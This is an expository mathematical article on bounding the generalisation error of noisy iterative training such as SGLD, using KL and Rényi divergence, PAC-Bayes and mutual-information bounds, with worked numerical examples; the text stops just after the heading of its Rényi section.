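# Bounding the generalisation error of iterative training with KL and Rényi divergence

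## The generalisation gap, noisy training and the two divergences

Training a model means adjusting its parameters until it does well on a fixed set of examples. It usually does worse on new examples from the same source, and the difference in average performance is the *generalisation gap*. A generalisation bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on this gap without using new data. Some of these bounds compare the probability distribution over parameters that training produces with one fixed before looking at the data. The limit then depends on the number of training examples and on how far apart the two distributions are, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence or the related Rényi divergence.

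A held-out test set measures error on new data more simply, and usually more accurately, than a bound does. But it doesn't explain why the model generalises, whereas a small bound gives at least part of the explanation.

### Two risks

Let $S=(z_1,\dots,z_n)$ be the training set, $n$ independent draws from an unknown distribution $D$, and let $\ell(w,z)$ be the loss of a model with parameters $w$ on the example $z$. Then

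$$R(w)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}[\ell(w,z)],\qquad \hat R_S(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(w,z_i),\qquad \text{gap}=R(w)-\hat R_S(w).$$

$R$ is the *population risk* and $\hat R_S$ the *empirical risk*. In classification the usual loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so both risks are error rates.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, use the example of a shopper who wants to tell good mangoes from bad ones by colour and softness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all mangoes are good and the shopper has tasted 20. One rule draws a straight line across the colour–softness square and gets 2 of the 20 wrong, so its empirical risk is 0.10. If it misjudges 15% of all mangoes, its generalisation gap is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05. Another rule calls a mango good only if it exactly matches the colour and softness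 of a good mango already tasted. It gets all 20 right, but a new mango practically never matches an old one, so the rule calls every new mango bad and is wrong half the time, which makes its gap 0.5.

If the rule $w$ were chosen before the tasting, its empirical risk $\hat R_S(w)$ would be an average of $n$ independent terms with mean $R(w)$, so the two risks would differ by order $1/\sqrt n$. But training picks $w$ after seeing $S$, and picks it because $\hat R_S(w)$ is low, so this argument no longer applies.

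### Why counting functions does not explain test error

The classical way around this is to ask for a small gap for every function the model could represent, all at once. That works if the class of functions is limited enough, and one standard measure of its size is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Large neural networks break the argument. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 (50,000 training images in ten classes), and then trained the same networks again after replacing every label with a random one. These are the accuracies, in per cent, without data augmentation or weight decay:

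| Network | Parameters | True labels: train | True labels: test | Random labels: train | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Alexnet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, 3 layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |

A capacity measure such as the VC dimension has the same value for the true-label and random-label halves of the table. A bound based on it must cover the gap of about 90 points on random labels, so it cannot be close to Inception's gap of about 14 points on true labels. Parameter counts do not explain the differences between networks either, since the three networks are similar in size but have gaps of roughly 14, 24 and 48 points on true labels.

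The random-label runs used the same optimiser with the same settings, and they fitted the noise perfectly or almost perfectly. This is evidence against the idea that the training algorithm only reaches a small, well-behaved part of what the network can represent.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with $2n+d$ weights can fit any labelling of $n$ distinct points in $d$ dimensions, including random labels. The construction projects the points onto a line so that no two coincide, then puts the kink of one ReLU unit just before each point. The outputs of the units on the data form a triangular matrix with a non-zero diagonal. This matrix is invertible, so the output weights can be chosen to produce any labels. For CIFAR-10 images cropped to $28\times28\times3$, this takes 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth as many as the Inception network has.

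None of this rules out bounds that depend on the data as well as on the network, but noisy labels limit how small even those can be. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that if the best possible classifier still errs at rate $q$, a model that fits its noisy training set perfectly has a gap of at least $q$, however large $n$ is.

### The random-label test

The same experiment gives a check on any proposed bound. If a fair coin decides every label in a two-class task, in both the training set and new data, every classifier has a population error of exactly 1/2. A valid upper bound on the error that holds with probability $1-\delta$ must therefore be at least 1/2 on all but a fraction $\delta$ of such training sets. If it falls below 1/2 more often than that, the proof has a mistake, the setting breaks an assumption, or an estimate of one of the bound's terms is too low.

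Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2025), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, use two tasks of this kind: handwritten digits 0–4 against 5–9, and CIFAR-10 animals against vehicles. With 8,000 randomly labelled examples, their networks reached a training error of about 0.1, so a correct bound on the gap there must be at least about 0.4.

The test is easy to pass, since the trivial bound of 1 always does. It is hard to find one formula that gives at least 1/2 on coin-flip labels and well under 1/2 on real ones. A formula that doesn't depend on the labels cannot do this for a network that fits both.

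### Training as a map from data to a distribution

Training is random because of the starting point, the choice of examples at each step, and any noise added on purpose, so two runs on the same data give different parameters. One can therefore treat the algorithm as a map from a data set $S$ to a probability distribution over parameters. Dupuis, Haddouche and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Markov Algorithms through Entropy Flow Computations*, write iterative training as $X_{k+1}=F(X_k,U_k,S)$, where $U_k$ is the fresh randomness of step $k$. The distribution of the output given $S$ is called the *posterior* $\rho$, or $\rho_t$ at time $t$. The term comes from Bayesian statistics, but here the posterior need not come from Bayes' rule.

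The *prior* $\pi$ is a distribution over the same parameters that does not depend on $S$, though it may depend on the architecture or the scale of the initial weights. If $\rho=\pi$, the output does not depend on the training data and the gap is zero on average. The further $\rho$ moves from $\pi$, the more $w$ can have adapted to chance features of the sample.

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is the standard example. It is minibatch gradient descent with Gaussian noise added at every step:

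$$w_{k+1}=w_k-\eta\Big(\nabla L_{B_k}(w_k)+\frac{w_k}{\beta\sigma^2}\Big)+\sqrt{\frac{2\eta}{\beta}}\;\xi_k,\qquad \xi_k\sim N(0,I).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $B_k$ is the minibatch, and $L$ is the training loss, which is often a smooth stand-in such as cross-entropy even when the gap of interest concerns the error rate. The term $w_k/(\beta\sigma^2)$ is weight decay, a pull towards zero. Using the whole training set at each step and letting $\eta$ shrink to zero, with $t=\eta k$ held fixed, gives *Langevin dynamics* in continuous time:

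$$dW_t=-\Big(\nabla L_S(W_t)+\frac{W_t}{\beta\sigma^2}\Big)dt+\sqrt{\frac{2}{\beta}}\;dB_t,$$

where $B_t$ is Brownian motion.

The *inverse temperature* $\beta$ sets the noise level. At large $\beta$ (low temperature), the process is close to plain gradient descent on the training loss, while at small $\beta$ the noise and weight decay outweigh the gradient, so the data have little effect on the result.

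This shows in the distribution that Langevin dynamics leaves unchanged. Write $V(w)=L_S(w)+\|w\|^2/(2\beta\sigma^2)$, so that the drift is $-\nabla V$. The density $\rho_t$ obeys the Fokker–Planck equation, $\partial_t\rho_t=\nabla\cdot(\rho_t\nabla V+\beta^{-1}\nabla\rho_t)$. If $\rho\propto e^{-\beta V}$ then $\nabla\rho=-\beta\rho\nabla V$, the two terms in the bracket cancel, and nothing moves. Multiplying out $\beta V$ gives

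$$G_\beta(w)=\frac{1}{Z_\beta}\,e^{-\beta L_S(w)}\,\pi(w),\qquad \pi=N(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

with $Z_\beta$ the constant that makes the total probability 1. This is the *Gibbs posterior*: the prior, reweighted towards parameters with low training loss. For a non-negative, twice continuously differentiable loss, it is the only stationary distribution of the regularised dynamics, as Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, note. That does not mean that training gets there in a reasonable time. SGLD, with its finite steps and minibatches, settles only near it.

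The number of examples $n$ is the natural scale for $\beta$, because $\beta=n$ makes $G_\beta$ the ordinary Bayesian posterior when the training loss is the average negative log-likelihood. Maurer (2025), in *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures*, observes that most earlier bounds for the Gibbs posterior become vacuous once $\beta$ exceeds $n$. Vacuous bounds are appropriate for random labels, but on easier data models still generalise when $\beta$ is well above $n$.

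### KL and Rényi divergence

The *KL divergence* of the posterior from the prior is the average, over the posterior, of the log ratio of the two densities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\rho}\Big[\ln\frac{\rho(w)}{\pi(w)}\Big].$$

The KL divergence of $\rho$ from $\pi$ is zero only when the two agree, and it is infinite if $\rho$ gives positive probability to a region where $\pi$ gives none. It is also asymmetric, which *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) illustrates with a fair die and a die that only lands on even numbers. The divergence of the even die from the fair one is $\ln 2$, but in the other direction it is infinite, because the fair die can land on odd numbers and the even die cannot. The divergence is also infinite for training without any randomness, because the posterior is a single point, to which a Gaussian prior gives probability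 zero.

The *Rényi divergence* of order $\alpha$ averages a power of the ratio instead of its logarithm. For $\alpha>0$, $\alpha\neq1$,

$$D_\alpha(\rho\|\pi)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\int\rho(w)^\alpha\,\pi(w)^{1-\alpha}\,dw.$$

As $\alpha$ tends to 1, the Rényi divergence $D_\alpha$ becomes the KL divergence, and as $\alpha$ tends to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio of posterior to prior density. Higher orders give more weight to places where the posterior is much denser than the prior. The order makes no difference when the ratio is constant wherever the posterior has mass. For example, if $\rho$ is $\pi$ restricted to a region of prior probability $p$, then $D_\alpha=\ln(1/p)$ at every order. (The even die is the case $p=1/2$.) *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) works out this example. Here the divergence measures how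 much of the prior the training has ruled out.

The arguments that follow training step by step lean on three properties.

- **Rényi divergence never decreases as its order increases.** So $\mathrm{KL}\le D_2\le D_\infty$, and a ceiling on a higher order is also a ceiling on KL. The converse fails badly. Van Erven and Harremoës give a double-exponential distribution whose KL divergence from a standard Gaussian is finite while every order above 1 is infinite, because its tails are heavier than the Gaussian's.
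- **Processing cannot increase either divergence.** Apply the same operation, random or not, to a draw from $\rho$ and to a draw from $\pi$, and the two results are no easier to tell apart than the draws were. This is the *data processing inequality*. Rounding the weights, say, or keeping only the last iterate of a run can only bring the two distributions closer. It also has a consequence for training itself. One more step of Langevin dynamics leaves the Gibbs posterior as it was, so that step cannot move $\rho_t$ further from it.
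- **KL obeys a chain rule.** The KL divergence between two whole sequences of iterates is the sum of what each step contributes given the steps before it:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_{0:K}\|\pi_{0:K})=\mathrm{KL}(\rho_0\|\pi_0)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\rho_{k|0:k-1}\|\pi_{k|0:k-1})\big].$$

By the data processing inequality, the left side is at least the divergence between the distributions of the final iterates alone, which is the quantity needed for a generalisation bound. Rényi divergence also adds up over independent coordinates, but for orders other than 1 it has no such formula for dependent steps.

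### Gaussians

For two Gaussians with the same variance and means a vector $m$ apart, both divergences have a short closed form. The log ratio of $N(m,\sigma^2I)$ to $N(0,\sigma^2I)$ at $w$ is $(2\,w\cdot m-\|m\|^2)/(2\sigma^2)$, and $w$ averages to $m$ under the first, so

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{\|m\|^2}{2\sigma^2},\qquad D_\alpha=\alpha\,\frac{\|m\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

At infinite order, the Rényi divergence between two Gaussians with the same variance is infinite whenever their means differ. The Gaussian case matters because, given the current parameters, the next iterate of full-batch SGLD is exactly Gaussian with variance $2\eta/\beta$, whatever the gradient.

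If each of the 1,649,402 parameters of the Inception network moves by $0.1\sigma$, the KL divergence is about 8,250. The generalisation bounds depend on the size of the divergence relative to $n$, so this is modest for 50,000 images. If each parameter moves by $0.3\sigma$, the divergence is about 74,000, which is more than the number of images.

Temperature affects the KL divergence through the posterior's variance as well as its mean. Suppose a single parameter has prior $N(0,1)$ and training loss $\tfrac12(w-\bar z)^2$, where the data mean $\bar z$ equals 1. The Gibbs posterior is Gaussian with mean $\beta/(1+\beta)$ and variance $1/(1+\beta)$. Its KL divergence from the prior is 0.22 at $\beta=1$, 1.16 at $\beta=10$, 2.30 at $\beta=100$ and 3.45 at $\beta=1000$. By $\beta=100$ the mean has almost stopped moving, so the later growth, about 1.15 for every tenfold increase in $\beta$, comes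 almost entirely from the posterior getting narrower. With $d$ independent parameters of this kind, this growth is $d$ times as large.

### Notation

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $n$ | number of training examples in the data set $S$ |
| $\delta$ | allowed failure probability: a bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $S$ |
| $\pi$ | prior |
| $\rho_t$ | posterior at training time $t$ (plain $\rho$ where the time does not matter) |
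| $\beta$, $\eta$ | inverse temperature and step size |
| $\sigma^2$ | variance of a Gaussian prior |
| $\alpha$ | order of the Rényi divergence |
| $\kappa$ | log-Sobolev constant, which sets how fast noise wears down the KL divergence; $\kappa=1/\sigma^2$ for a Gaussian of variance $\sigma^2$ |

This notation varies between papers. For instance, Maurer and colleagues use $\alpha$ for the log-Sobolev constant and $\kappa$ for the relative entropy between two coin flips, and Harel and colleagues write $N$ for the number of examples.

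## From KL divergence to a bound on the gap

A rough calculation gives the size of the bound. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, and a model $w$ is fixed before seeing any data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the standard tail bound for averages of independent bounded terms, the gap of $w$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. So on a typical data set, the models with a gap above $\varepsilon$ hold at most about that fraction of the prior's probability. A posterior confined to a region of prior probability $p$ has a KL divergence of at least $\ln(1/p)$ from the prior, so a posterior confined to these models has a KL divergence of roughly $2n\varepsilon^2$ or more. Solving for $\varepsilon$ suggests that a posterior with KL divergence $K$ has a gap of at most about $\sqrt{K/2n}$.

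We can make this rigorous using an inequality that replaces an average over the posterior with an average over the prior, and a tail bound on the loss of a fixed model.

### Moving an average from posterior to prior

For any bounded function $h$ of the parameters and any distributions $\rho$ and $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\rho}[h(w)]\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\pi}\big[e^{h(w)}\big].$$

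This is the *change-of-measure inequality* of Donsker and Varadhan. The short proof in Alquier (2021), *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, reweights the prior by $e^h$ to get a new distribution $\pi_h(w)=\pi(w)e^{h(w)}/\mathbb{E}_\pi[e^h]$. Taking the log of $\rho/\pi_h$ and averaging over $\rho$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi_h)=\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)-\mathbb{E}_\rho[h]+\ln\mathbb{E}_\pi[e^h].$$

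The left side is a KL divergence, so it can't be negative, and the inequality follows.

Equality holds exactly when $\rho=\pi_h$. With $h=-\beta L_S$, $\pi_h$ is the Gibbs posterior, so it minimises $\mathbb{E}_\rho[L_S]+\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)/\beta$ over all distributions $\rho$. No posterior with the same or smaller KL divergence from $\pi$ has a lower average training loss.

To get at the gap, choose $h(w)=\lambda\,(R(w)-\hat R_S(w))$ for some $\lambda>0$, and write $R(\rho)$ and $\hat R_S(\rho)$ for the two risks averaged over $w\sim\rho$. Then

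$$\lambda\big(R(\rho)-\hat R_S(\rho)\big)\le \mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln M_S,\qquad M_S=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\pi}\big[e^{\lambda(R(w)-\hat R_S(w))}\big].$$

The quantity $M_S$ depends on the data and the prior but not on $\rho$, so the training algorithm enters only through the KL divergence.

The tail bound controls $M_S$. Call the loss *sub-Gaussian* with variance $\nu^2$ if $\mathbb{E}_z[e^{t(R(w)-\ell(w,z))}]\le e^{t^2\nu^2/2}$ for every $w$ and every real $t$. (Most papers write $\sigma^2$ for this, which would clash with the variance of the prior.) Any loss between 0 and 1 qualifies with $\nu=1/2$, whatever the data distribution. The $n$ examples are independent, so their exponential averages multiply, and $\mathbb{E}_S[e^{\lambda(R(w)-\hat R_S(w))}]\le e^{\lambda^2\nu^2/2n}$ for each fixed $w$. Averaging over the prior and swapping the order of the two averages gives

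$$\mathbb{E}_S[M_S]=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_S\big[e^{\lambda(R(w)-\hat R_S(w))}\big]\le e^{\lambda^2\nu^2/2n}.$$

The remaining results come from combining these two displayed formulas, which gives either a bound on the gap averaged over data sets or one that holds for most individual data sets.

### The average gap and mutual information

Let $\rho_S$ be the posterior that training produces from the data set $S$. Average the inequality over $S$. Since the logarithm is concave, $\mathbb{E}_S[\ln M_S]\le\ln\mathbb{E}_S[M_S]\le\lambda^2\nu^2/2n$, so the average gap is at most $\mathbb{E}_S[\mathrm{KL}(\rho_S\|\pi)]/\lambda+\lambda\nu^2/2n$. The best $\lambda$ makes the two terms equal, which gives

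$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(W)-\hat R_S(W)\big]\le\sqrt{\frac{2\nu^2}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathrm{KL}(\rho_S\|\pi)\big]}.$$

This is true for every prior that ignores the data, so one may as well pick the best. Let $\bar\rho=\mathbb{E}_S[\rho_S]$ be the distribution of outputs averaged over data sets. Splitting $\ln(\rho_S/\pi)$ into $\ln(\rho_S/\bar\rho)+\ln(\bar\rho/\pi)$ and averaging,

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathrm{KL}(\rho_S\|\pi)\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathrm{KL}(\rho_S\|\bar\rho)\big]}_{I(W;S)}+\mathrm{KL}(\bar\rho\|\pi).$$

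Only $\mathrm{KL}(\bar\rho\|\pi)$ depends on the prior, and it vanishes when $\pi=\bar\rho$. What remains is the *mutual information* $I(W;S)$ between the output and the data, and with it the bound

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[R(W)-\hat R_S(W)]\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\nu^2\,I(W;S)}{n}},$$

where the absolute value comes from repeating the argument with negative $\lambda$. Russo and Zou proved a version for finite sets of models. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, extended it to infinite sets and put it in this form. Their proof applies the change of measure to the empirical risk instead of the gap, and assumes that the empirical risk stays sub-Gaussian when $w$ is random as well. That can fail when the population risk varies with $w$. The gap has mean zero for every $w$, so working with it repairs the step and leaves the theorem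 unchanged.

The choice of prior can matter a lot. For example, with one parameter, loss $\tfrac12(w-z)^2$ and $n=100$ examples drawn from $N(1,1)$, the Gibbs posterior at $\beta=100$ built from the prior $N(0,1)$ has an average KL divergence of 2.31 from that prior. The averaged output distribution $\bar\rho$ is Gaussian with mean 0.99 and variance 0.020, and the mutual information is only 0.34. The other 1.96 is the KL divergence between $\bar\rho$ and $N(0,1)$. It comes from the move from a broad region around 0 to a narrow one around 1, which would happen with nearly any data set and has no bearing on overfitting.

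We can't compute $\bar\rho$ in practice because it depends on the unknown data distribution. But by the identity, $\mathbb{E}_S[\mathrm{KL}(\rho_S\|\pi)]$ is at least $I(W;S)$, so an upper bound on this expected KL divergence for any convenient prior $\pi$ also bounds the mutual information.

### A bound for the data set at hand

An average over data sets is no certificate for a particular one. For that, apply Markov's inequality to $M_S$, which exceeds $\mathbb{E}_S[M_S]/\delta$ on at most a fraction $\delta$ of data sets. For a loss between 0 and 1, this gives with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $\rho$ at once,

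$$R(\rho)\le\hat R_S(\rho)+\frac{\lambda}{8n}+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}.$$

This is a *PAC-Bayes* theorem ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"), in a form due to Catoni. It holds for all posteriors simultaneously, so one can choose any $\rho$ after seeing the data and still use the bound. The right-hand side is linear in the training risk and the KL divergence, so the Gibbs posterior for the same loss, with $\beta=\lambda$, minimises it.

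We must fix $\lambda$ in advance, but its best value depends on the KL divergence. With $n=10{,}000$, $\delta=0.05$ and a KL divergence of 1,000, the best choice is about 9,000, which bounds the gap by 0.22. If we had expected a KL divergence of 10,000, we would have chosen $\lambda\approx28{,}000$, which gives a bound of 0.39 for the same KL divergence of 1,000. A union bound over a grid of values lets us choose $\lambda$ from the grid after we know the KL divergence, and adds only a small logarithmic term.

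A neater fix is a different $h$. Write

$$\mathrm{kl}(p\|q)=p\ln\frac pq+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

for the KL divergence between two coin flips with probabilities $p$ and $q$, and take $h(w)=n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R_S(w)\|R(w))$. The change-of-measure step and the Markov step go through as before. Maurer showed that the exponential average is now at most $2\sqrt n$, and since $\mathrm{kl}$ is convex, the divergence between the averaged risks is no larger than the average divergence. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $\rho$,

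$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R_S(\rho)\,\big\|\,R(\rho)\big)\le B,\qquad B=\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}.$$

There are two ways to turn this into a bound on $R(\rho)$. Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{kl}(p\|q)\ge2(p-q)^2$, gives the square-root form

$$R(\rho)\le\hat R_S(\rho)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}},$$

which matches the rough calculation apart from the logarithm. The tighter route is to *invert* $\mathrm{kl}$ and take the largest $q$ with $\mathrm{kl}(\hat R_S(\rho)\|q)\le B$. There is no closed formula in general, but bisection finds $q$ in a few steps. At zero training error, $\mathrm{kl}(0\|q)=-\ln(1-q)$, so the bound is $1-e^{-B}$.

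With $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the logarithm is 8.3 and the upper limits on the risk are:

| KL | Training error 0: square root | Training error 0: inverted | Training error 0.05: square root | Training error 0.05: inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.074 | 0.011 | 0.124 | 0.089 |
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.096 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

For the zero-error model at a KL divergence of 1,000, one formula bounds the gap by 0.22 and the other bounds the risk by 0.10. Inverting helps most when the training error and $B$ are both small, because flips of a coin that almost never lands heads vary much less than flips of a fair one. The bound then shrinks like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. Once the KL divergence equals the number of examples, both forms are vacuous for balanced binary classification.

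Papers often replace the inversion with an explicit upper limit, $\hat R_S+\sqrt{2\hat R_SB}+2B$, which Maurer and colleagues also use. It is convenient in proofs but loses much of the advantage, so numerical certificates should use the exact inverse. For a KL divergence of 1,000, the limit is 0.20 at zero training error. At a training error of 0.05 it is 0.35, while the plain square root gives 0.27.

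The logarithmic terms matter much less. An early version by McAllester has $\ln(1/\delta)+\tfrac52\ln n+8$ in place of $\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)$ and $2n-1$ in place of $2n$. At a KL divergence of 1,000, it gives 0.227, compared with 0.225 for the newer version. Alquier reports that replacing $\mathrm{kl}$ with another convex function doesn't seem to improve the bound in expectation by more than the $\ln(2\sqrt n)$ term. Improving such a bound substantially requires lowering the KL divergence.

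If there are only $M$ possible models and the prior is uniform, a posterior concentrated on one of them has a KL divergence of $\ln M$, and the theorem reduces to an ordinary union bound. With 100 classifiers and 1,000 examples, Alquier computes a gap of about 0.06. His other example is a network with 10,000 inputs, 100 hidden units and 1,000,100 weights, each restricted to $\pm1$. A posterior concentrated on a single setting of these weights has a KL divergence of about 693,000, and with 10,000 examples the square-root formula gives 5.9. Alquier prints 13.58, but either bound is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. A posterior spread over many settings that all fit the data has a much smaller KL divergence, which is the main reason to study randomised training.

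The theorem averages over $\rho$, so it applies to a network that draws new weights from $\rho$ for each prediction. A guarantee for a single draw depends on the log density ratio at that model, which leads to Rényi divergence.

*Generalization Bounds* (Hellström, Durisi and colleagues, 2025) traces the PAC-Bayes bound to work by Shawe-Taylor and Williamson and by McAllester in the late 1990s, and the recent information-theoretic work behind the average bound to Russo and Zou and to Xu and Raginsky. It describes the two lines of research as running almost in parallel until recently. The proof of the average bound uses Jensen's inequality where the PAC-Bayes proof uses Markov's, but the guarantees differ more than the proofs. Mutual information is an average over data sets, so a value of 1,000 is compatible with a KL divergence of 20,000 on one data set in twenty and almost zero on the rest.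 Xu and Raginsky's high-probability bound divides the mutual information by the failure probability $\delta$. At $I(W;S)=1{,}000$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, it limits the gap only to 2.0, whereas PAC-Bayes gives 0.22 when the KL divergence on the actual data set is 1,000.

### Why the prior cannot depend on the data

Both routes swap the order of the averages over data sets and over the prior. The tail bound applies to a fixed $w$, and a draw from the prior can be treated as fixed only if the prior does not depend on the data. If $\pi$ depends on $S$, it can put more weight on models that happen to perform well on $S$, and then we have no useful bound on $\mathbb{E}_S[M_S]$.

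The bound can fail if the prior depends on the training sample. In the mango shopper example, suppose the "prior" and the posterior are both concentrated on the rule that accepts only exact matches of the good mangoes among the 20 tasted. Then the KL divergence and the training error are both zero, and the inverted bound with $\delta=0.05$ puts the risk at no more than 0.23, but the actual risk is 0.5 on every sample.

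The prior may still depend on the data distribution (as $\bar\rho$ does), or on examples that the bound leaves out of its empirical risk. Tight numerical certificates usually use a prior of the second kind.

### When the information is infinite

One objection is that most training doesn't look like this. If an algorithm is deterministic and its output varies continuously with the data, as in gradient descent from a fixed starting point, the KL divergence of its output distribution from $\bar\rho$ is infinite. The same is true with a Gaussian prior in place of $\bar\rho$. So $I(W;S)$ is infinite and the bound is vacuous, although the algorithm may generalise very well. In the one-parameter example above, the average gap is $\beta/((1+\beta)n)$, which never exceeds $1/n$, but the mutual information grows without limit, like $\tfrac12\ln(\beta/n)$, as the noise goes to zero.

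Computers store weights in finite precision, which keeps $I(W;S)$ finite but can still leave the bound too large to be useful. The Inception network's 1,649,402 weights at 32 bits each allow up to 37 million nats, and with 50,000 images the bound then comes to about 19. A better reply to infinite information is that $I(W;S)$ measures more than generalisation requires, and two constructions measure less.

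Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, look at one example at a time. The average gap is the mean over $i$ of the difference between the loss of $W$ on a fresh example and its loss on $z_i$. Applying the change of measure to each pair $(W,z_i)$ separately gives

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[R(W)-\hat R_S(W)]\big|\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{2\nu^2\,I(W;z_i)}.$$

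The *individual-sample bound* is never looser than the original. Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning* that this follows from the chain rule and Jensen's inequality, because the terms $I(W;z_i)$ add up to at most $I(W;S)$ for independent examples and the square root is concave. The bound can also be finite when $I(W;S)$ is infinite. For example, the mean of $n$ independent Gaussian numbers has infinite mutual information with the whole list but only $\tfrac12\ln\frac{n}{n-1}\approx\frac1{2n}$ with any one of them. With continuous data, the bound is still infinite for an algorithm that stores a copy of its training set in its weights, because each $I(W;z_i)$ is infinite.

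Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, remove the infinity. They draw $2n$ examples, arrange them in $n$ pairs $\tilde Z$, and flip a fair coin $r_i$ for each pair to decide which member goes into the training set. The *conditional mutual information* $I(W;r\,|\,\tilde Z)$ measures how much the trained model $W$ reveals about the coin flips, and so about which examples it was trained on, to someone who already has all $2n$ examples.

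Because training doesn't use the other member of each pair, the average gap equals the average difference in loss between unused and used examples. If the coins were independent of $W$, this difference would be a mean of $n$ terms between $-1$ and $1$ with random signs, which is sub-Gaussian with variance $1/n$. The change of measure then gives, for losses between 0 and 1,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(W)-\hat R_S(W)\big]\le\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,I(W;r\,|\,\tilde Z)}.$$

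There are only $n$ coins, so the information never exceeds $n\ln2$ and the bound is finite for any algorithm. The bound may still be uninformative, since it equals $\sqrt{2\ln2}\approx1.18$ when the information reaches this limit. Chu and Raginsky (2023) note that it helps only when the information grows more slowly than $n$. Their paper, *A Unified Framework for Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, derives the mutual-information, conditional and PAC-Bayes bounds from one change-of-measure lemma.

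It isn't obvious which version is tightest, even in very simple problems. Lu, Frey and colleagues (2026), in *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors*, compare several on estimating a coin's bias $p$. The output $W$ is the fraction of heads in $n$ flips and the loss is $(W-z)^2$, for which the exact average gap is $2p(1-p)/n$. With $p=0.4$ and $n=100$, and a Gaussian approximation to the entropy of the number of heads, the formulas give:

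| Quantity | Information term (nats) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Exact average gap | – | 0.0048 |
| Mutual information, $I(W;S)$ | 3.0 | 0.12 |
| Individual sample, $I(W;z_i)$ | 0.0050 | 0.050 |
| Conditional, all pairs together | 2.7 | 0.23 |
| Conditional, one pair at a time | 0.0025 | 0.071 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The conditional bound is worse than the original here because $W$ has only 101 possible values, which keeps $I(W;S)$ small. The leave-one-out version draws $n+1$ examples, omits one, and measures how much the model reveals about which one was omitted. It takes less computation, with $n+1$ possible training sets instead of $2^n$, but in this problem it does not shrink as $n$ grows, because the model and the full list together reveal whether the missing flip was heads or tails, however many flips there are. Even the best bound in the table is ten times too large. The information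 per example is of order $1/n$, the same order as the gap, but the bound takes its square root, which is of order $1/\sqrt n$.

Lu and colleagues place all of these bounds in one family. They draw $n+m$ examples, divide them into $k$ equal blocks, and pick the training examples at random within each block. Setting $m=k=1$ gives the leave-one-out bound, and $m=k=n$ gives the pairwise conditional one. As $m$ goes to infinity, $k=1$ recovers the mutual-information bound and $k=n$ the individual-sample bound, at least for bounded losses and a finite set of models. Intermediate settings give new bounds. In two of their test problems, leaving one example out of each of $m$ blocks gives tighter bounds than both the individual-sample and the pairwise versions. Lu and colleagues tighten these further by conditioning on one of the extra examples instead of a whole block.

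Another line of work discards information in $W$ that has no effect on the loss. One can replace the weights with the model's predictions on the $2n$ examples, then the predictions with their losses, then the losses with the difference within each pair. Each quantity is a function of the one before, so by the data processing inequality the information cannot increase. Lu and colleagues follow this sequence to the quantity that gives the tightest bound, which characterises the gap exactly in some settings. Bounds built from losses are less general, because they hold only for the loss function used, while a bound on the information in the weights covers every loss that meets the tail condition.

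Bouyahia and colleagues extend the mutual-information and individual-sample bounds to data augmentation, where training replaces each image with randomly shifted or rotated copies. Their bound has a term for the information the trained model contains about the original data, one for how far augmentation moves the data distribution, and one for how sensitive the result is to the particular augmentations. Stronger augmentation lowers the information term and raises the other two, which fits the common experience that augmentation helps when mild but hurts when extreme.

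## Bounds that use Rényi divergence

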